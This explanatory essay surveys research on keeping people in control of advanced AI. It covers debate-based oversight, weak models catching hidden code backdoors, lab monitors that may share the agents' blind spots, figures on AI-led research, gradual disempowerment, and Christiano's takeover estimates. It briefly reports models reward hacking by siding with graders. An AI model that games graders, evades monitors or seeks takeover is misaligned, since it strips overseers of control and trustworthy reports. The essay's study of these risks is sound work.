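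In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge. Suppose the judge is a councillor reviewing a footbridge design. One model might claim that the design is sound and the other that page 212 puts the footings in the wrong place, so the councillor would only have to understand that page.

Debate between two models works if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If so, and if both models argue perfectly, a judge can in theory settle far harder questions than by checking answers directly. Direct checking covers NP, the class of problems whose answers can be confirmed with a short proof, while debate covers PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins certain board games with perfect play.

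Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps people answer questions correctly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, after two models that had the text argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. They lacked only information, but people supervising a more capable system would also lack its ability.

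Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, with weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games. They looked at a gap in general skill that would give the stronger player about 91% of the points in chess. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% when it had to catch a hidden backdoor in code.

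The volume of work is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company oversees its own AI agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent went to people.

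People therefore saw about one flagged transcript in 2,000. That may be a sensible use of their time, but they then depend on the monitors to select the right cases. If a monitor has the same blind spot as the agents it watches, people may never see the transcripts that matter.

Even mathematics, which has unusually good checks, creates a lot of work for reviewers. OpenAI published a batch of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A single sign error led to all three withdrawals.

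### People as research partners

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues against building AI that improves itself without human involvement. Weston and Foerster want people to do more than supervise. They propose co-improvement, in which developers would train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and writing down the values a system should follow. They argue that skills improve faster when developers target them, as happened with coding, and that nobody has put similar effort into collaboration.

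They give two reasons to prefer collaboration. It should be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and researchers took many wrong turns on the way to past breakthroughs, a search that a good partner could shorten. It should also be safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to change direction. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs.

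The first reason is temporary by Weston and Foerster's own account. They expect AI eventually to surpass people at every task by a large margin, and successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. Yet they also say people will be "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of all decision-making. Once AI is better at everything, people can be necessary only because somebody has decided that they must be. They don't explain what would keep that decision in place if a competitor could get ahead by leaving people out.

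### How much people still do in AI research

Three companies have published figures on this, and they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers delegated to agents. The company estimates that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so the increases may only show that researchers became better at choosing what to delegate. The figures also exclude work that researchers did not delegate.

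Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on the code that runs finished models. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

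At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people, and Claude did none of it entirely alone, 凤凰网 reports. Claude also helped produce the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

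Google DeepMind's safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it with people still involved. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also stressed that people would keep oversight, and didn't claim that the process runs by itself (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

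Both accounts can be right, since AI may improve a model without speeding up the whole process that produced it. Google also released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. Still, an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Outside evidence suggests a real but moderate speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

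A person can also be involved without having much control. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The approval adds no information if the engineer always says yes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that companies track whether people's ability to oversee research keeps pace with its speed, because tests of AI capability can't measure this.

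### People and machines as one culture

Some researchers see people and AI as participants in the same culture, and think it is misleading to treat them as two sides. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection, and argue that machines now take part in all three. A model can invent a move in a game, teach it to people, or influence which moves they come across. People remain involved because they are the ones who live in the culture, and they contribute new variations and choose among those available.

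The best support for this picture comes from the game of Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs surpassed the best players, people's moves became better and more original. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and others, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which an algorithm took one place in a chain of people who learned a puzzle from one another. The algorithm helped those who came right after it, but people further down the chain soon lost the benefit.

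Brinkmann is optimistic about where this leads. "In that shared cultural space, things naturally align," he told Communications of the ACM. His colleague Hiromu Yakura warned in the same article that people could lose diversity of language. Mutual adaptation makes both outcomes possible, because people and machines can also align when people change their habits to suit the machine. Go players can judge a borrowed move by the result of the game, but most of culture has no such objective test.

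Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Human-AI Coevolution*. They describe a loop in which people's choices become training data, and the trained system then influences their next choices. A navigation app, for example, may give each driver a sensible route and still increase traffic or emissions across a city. Pedreschi and colleagues want researchers to study the loop as a whole, because studying the app or the drivers alone would not explain the result.

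Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) don't see a large model as a partner. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares such models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered. On this view, people supply nearly everything of value in the model, and questions about control are about who runs the technology and on what terms. The comparison fits a chatbot that repeats what walkers have written about a footbridge, but it fits less well when a system learns from a proof checker or an experiment. AI has now proved theorems that nobody had written down.

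Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from societies of AI agents and people, and compare it with earlier transitions such as the emergence of multicellular life. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a cell in an animal's body is part of something far more capable than itself but can't leave, and the body routinely destroys cells for the good of the whole. Bratton and colleagues call for people to learn how to govern these societies, which suggests that they don't expect a good outcome automatically.

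### People as a shrinking source

Silver and Sutton propose that agents should learn mainly from experience, which implies a much smaller role for human data. People would still choose what to measure, but the agents' own data would grow with every action, so the human share could fall toward zero even if people wrote as much as ever. In AlphaProof, human proofs already made up about 0.1% of the total.

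People would also contribute differently. Someone who wears a heart-rate monitor supplies information about their health without telling the agent anything, and gets no opportunity to object to the exercise plan it is testing. Weston and Foerster quote Silver and Sutton's admission that autonomous learning "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". Silver and Sutton also see safety advantages. An agent that keeps learning could detect that it is upsetting people and adjust, and experiments in the physical world take time, which would slow self-improvement. This limit is weaker in software and mathematics, where an agent can run many tests in a day.

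### People who lose influence as they are needed less

Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence has helped keep institutions responsive to people, and that AI could remove it. People might still vote and shop, but a state that got its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. People's losses of economic and political influence could also reinforce each other, for example if those companies used their wealth to lobby for rules that suit them.

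The paper argues that people could lose their influence without hostile AI or any single leap in capability. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent because their rulers rely less on taxes from citizens, though political scientists dispute how much oil itself harms democracy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to meet basic needs. The last step assumes that nobody redistributes the new wealth, so it depends at least as much on politics as on technology. Much of the remedy the paper proposes is also political, and involves managing how AI enters the economy and supporting people's needs.

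Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a 2025 comment that the process is implausible if developers can make each AI system reliably do what its user intends at little extra cost. People could then have AI representatives that warn them of what is happening and defend their interests. This objection is strong for people who have such a representative and property or rights for it to defend, but weaker for those whose only bargaining power was their labour.

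*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenarios of Kulveit and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and raises a different objection, that gradual accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment or a political crisis could stop the construction of data centres or bring in a government that bans some uses of AI. Such an interruption would give people time to respond, though it could do a lot of damage in other ways.

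### Warnings of a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent preference training and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects a much faster loss of control. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do today, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Driverless*.

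Christiano also estimates a chance of about 10% that an AI takeover will happen in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the chance over three years near 50% if the laboratories fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He separately gives one chance in three that, without a slowdown, a system *able* to overthrow a government will exist within a year. That is consistent with his 10% estimate, since a system that could seize power might not try. These are all one expert's judgments, and other people can't recalculate them.

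Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares some of this worry. He calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026), and he hopes the whole industry will slow down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

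Christiano worries first that training rewards a model for scoring well with its graders, whether or not it has helped anyone. The tests on o3, in which later versions sided more with the grader, give this concern some experimental support. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than an even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they speed up AI research, which means relying on them before anyone has solved the problem.

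His short timescale depends on AI research accelerating sharply once AI does most of it. The measurements so far neither confirm nor rule that out. A rate of 1.9 times the historical one is far from an explosion, but the share of work that Claude leads grew more than 26-fold in six months. If limited computing power or the speed of real experiments soon slows progress, people will have longer to prepare.

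### Whether being needed keeps people in control

AI developers' need for human data doesn't guarantee that they will always have to take people into account. *Data Leverage* (2021), by Vincent, Li and colleagues, argues that because technology companies depend on the public's data, people could gain power over them by withholding it, supplying misleading data, or giving their data to a competitor. People would have to organise to do this. One walker who stops reporting closed bridges has no effect on a company with millions of users, and nobody can withdraw text that the company has already copied.

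AI may also need only a small amount of human data. In the simplest models of closed loops, one outside data point per round prevents total collapse. A developer can pay a few experts to investigate the questions that matter to its business. The need for some human data gives bargaining power to whoever can supply it, and there is little reason to expect that to be people in general.

Christiano denies that AI's need for fresh data would protect anyone. In Patel's summary, he explains why even a system trained entirely in a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. A lack of fresh data would limit what such a system knows about a changing world, but not necessarily what it can do. Its knowledge of footbridges might be badly out of date, for example, while it remained excellent at writing software, planning and persuasion.

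Kulveit and his co-authors accept that people have had influence because they were needed, so they fear what will happen if people are no longer needed. But the influence they describe came mainly from people's work, taxes and military service. Data is a weaker basis for bargaining than labour, because everything people have already written remains after they stop writing, whereas they produce nothing more once they stop working.

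Scarce labour has not always protected the people who supplied it, either. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that where land was plentiful and workers were few, landowners had a strong reason to tie peasants to the land, because free peasants could have demanded high wages. Le's model of people who look at footbridges has a milder version of the same problem. The chatbot always needs some of them to go and look, but when looking is equally burdensome for everyone, they are no better off than if the chatbot had never existed.

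Information about what people want might seem to be the one thing that only people can ever supply, but it gives them influence only over a machine that aims to satisfy those wants, as in Russell's proposal. A machine with another aim might study people's wishes just as closely to predict what they will do or to persuade them.
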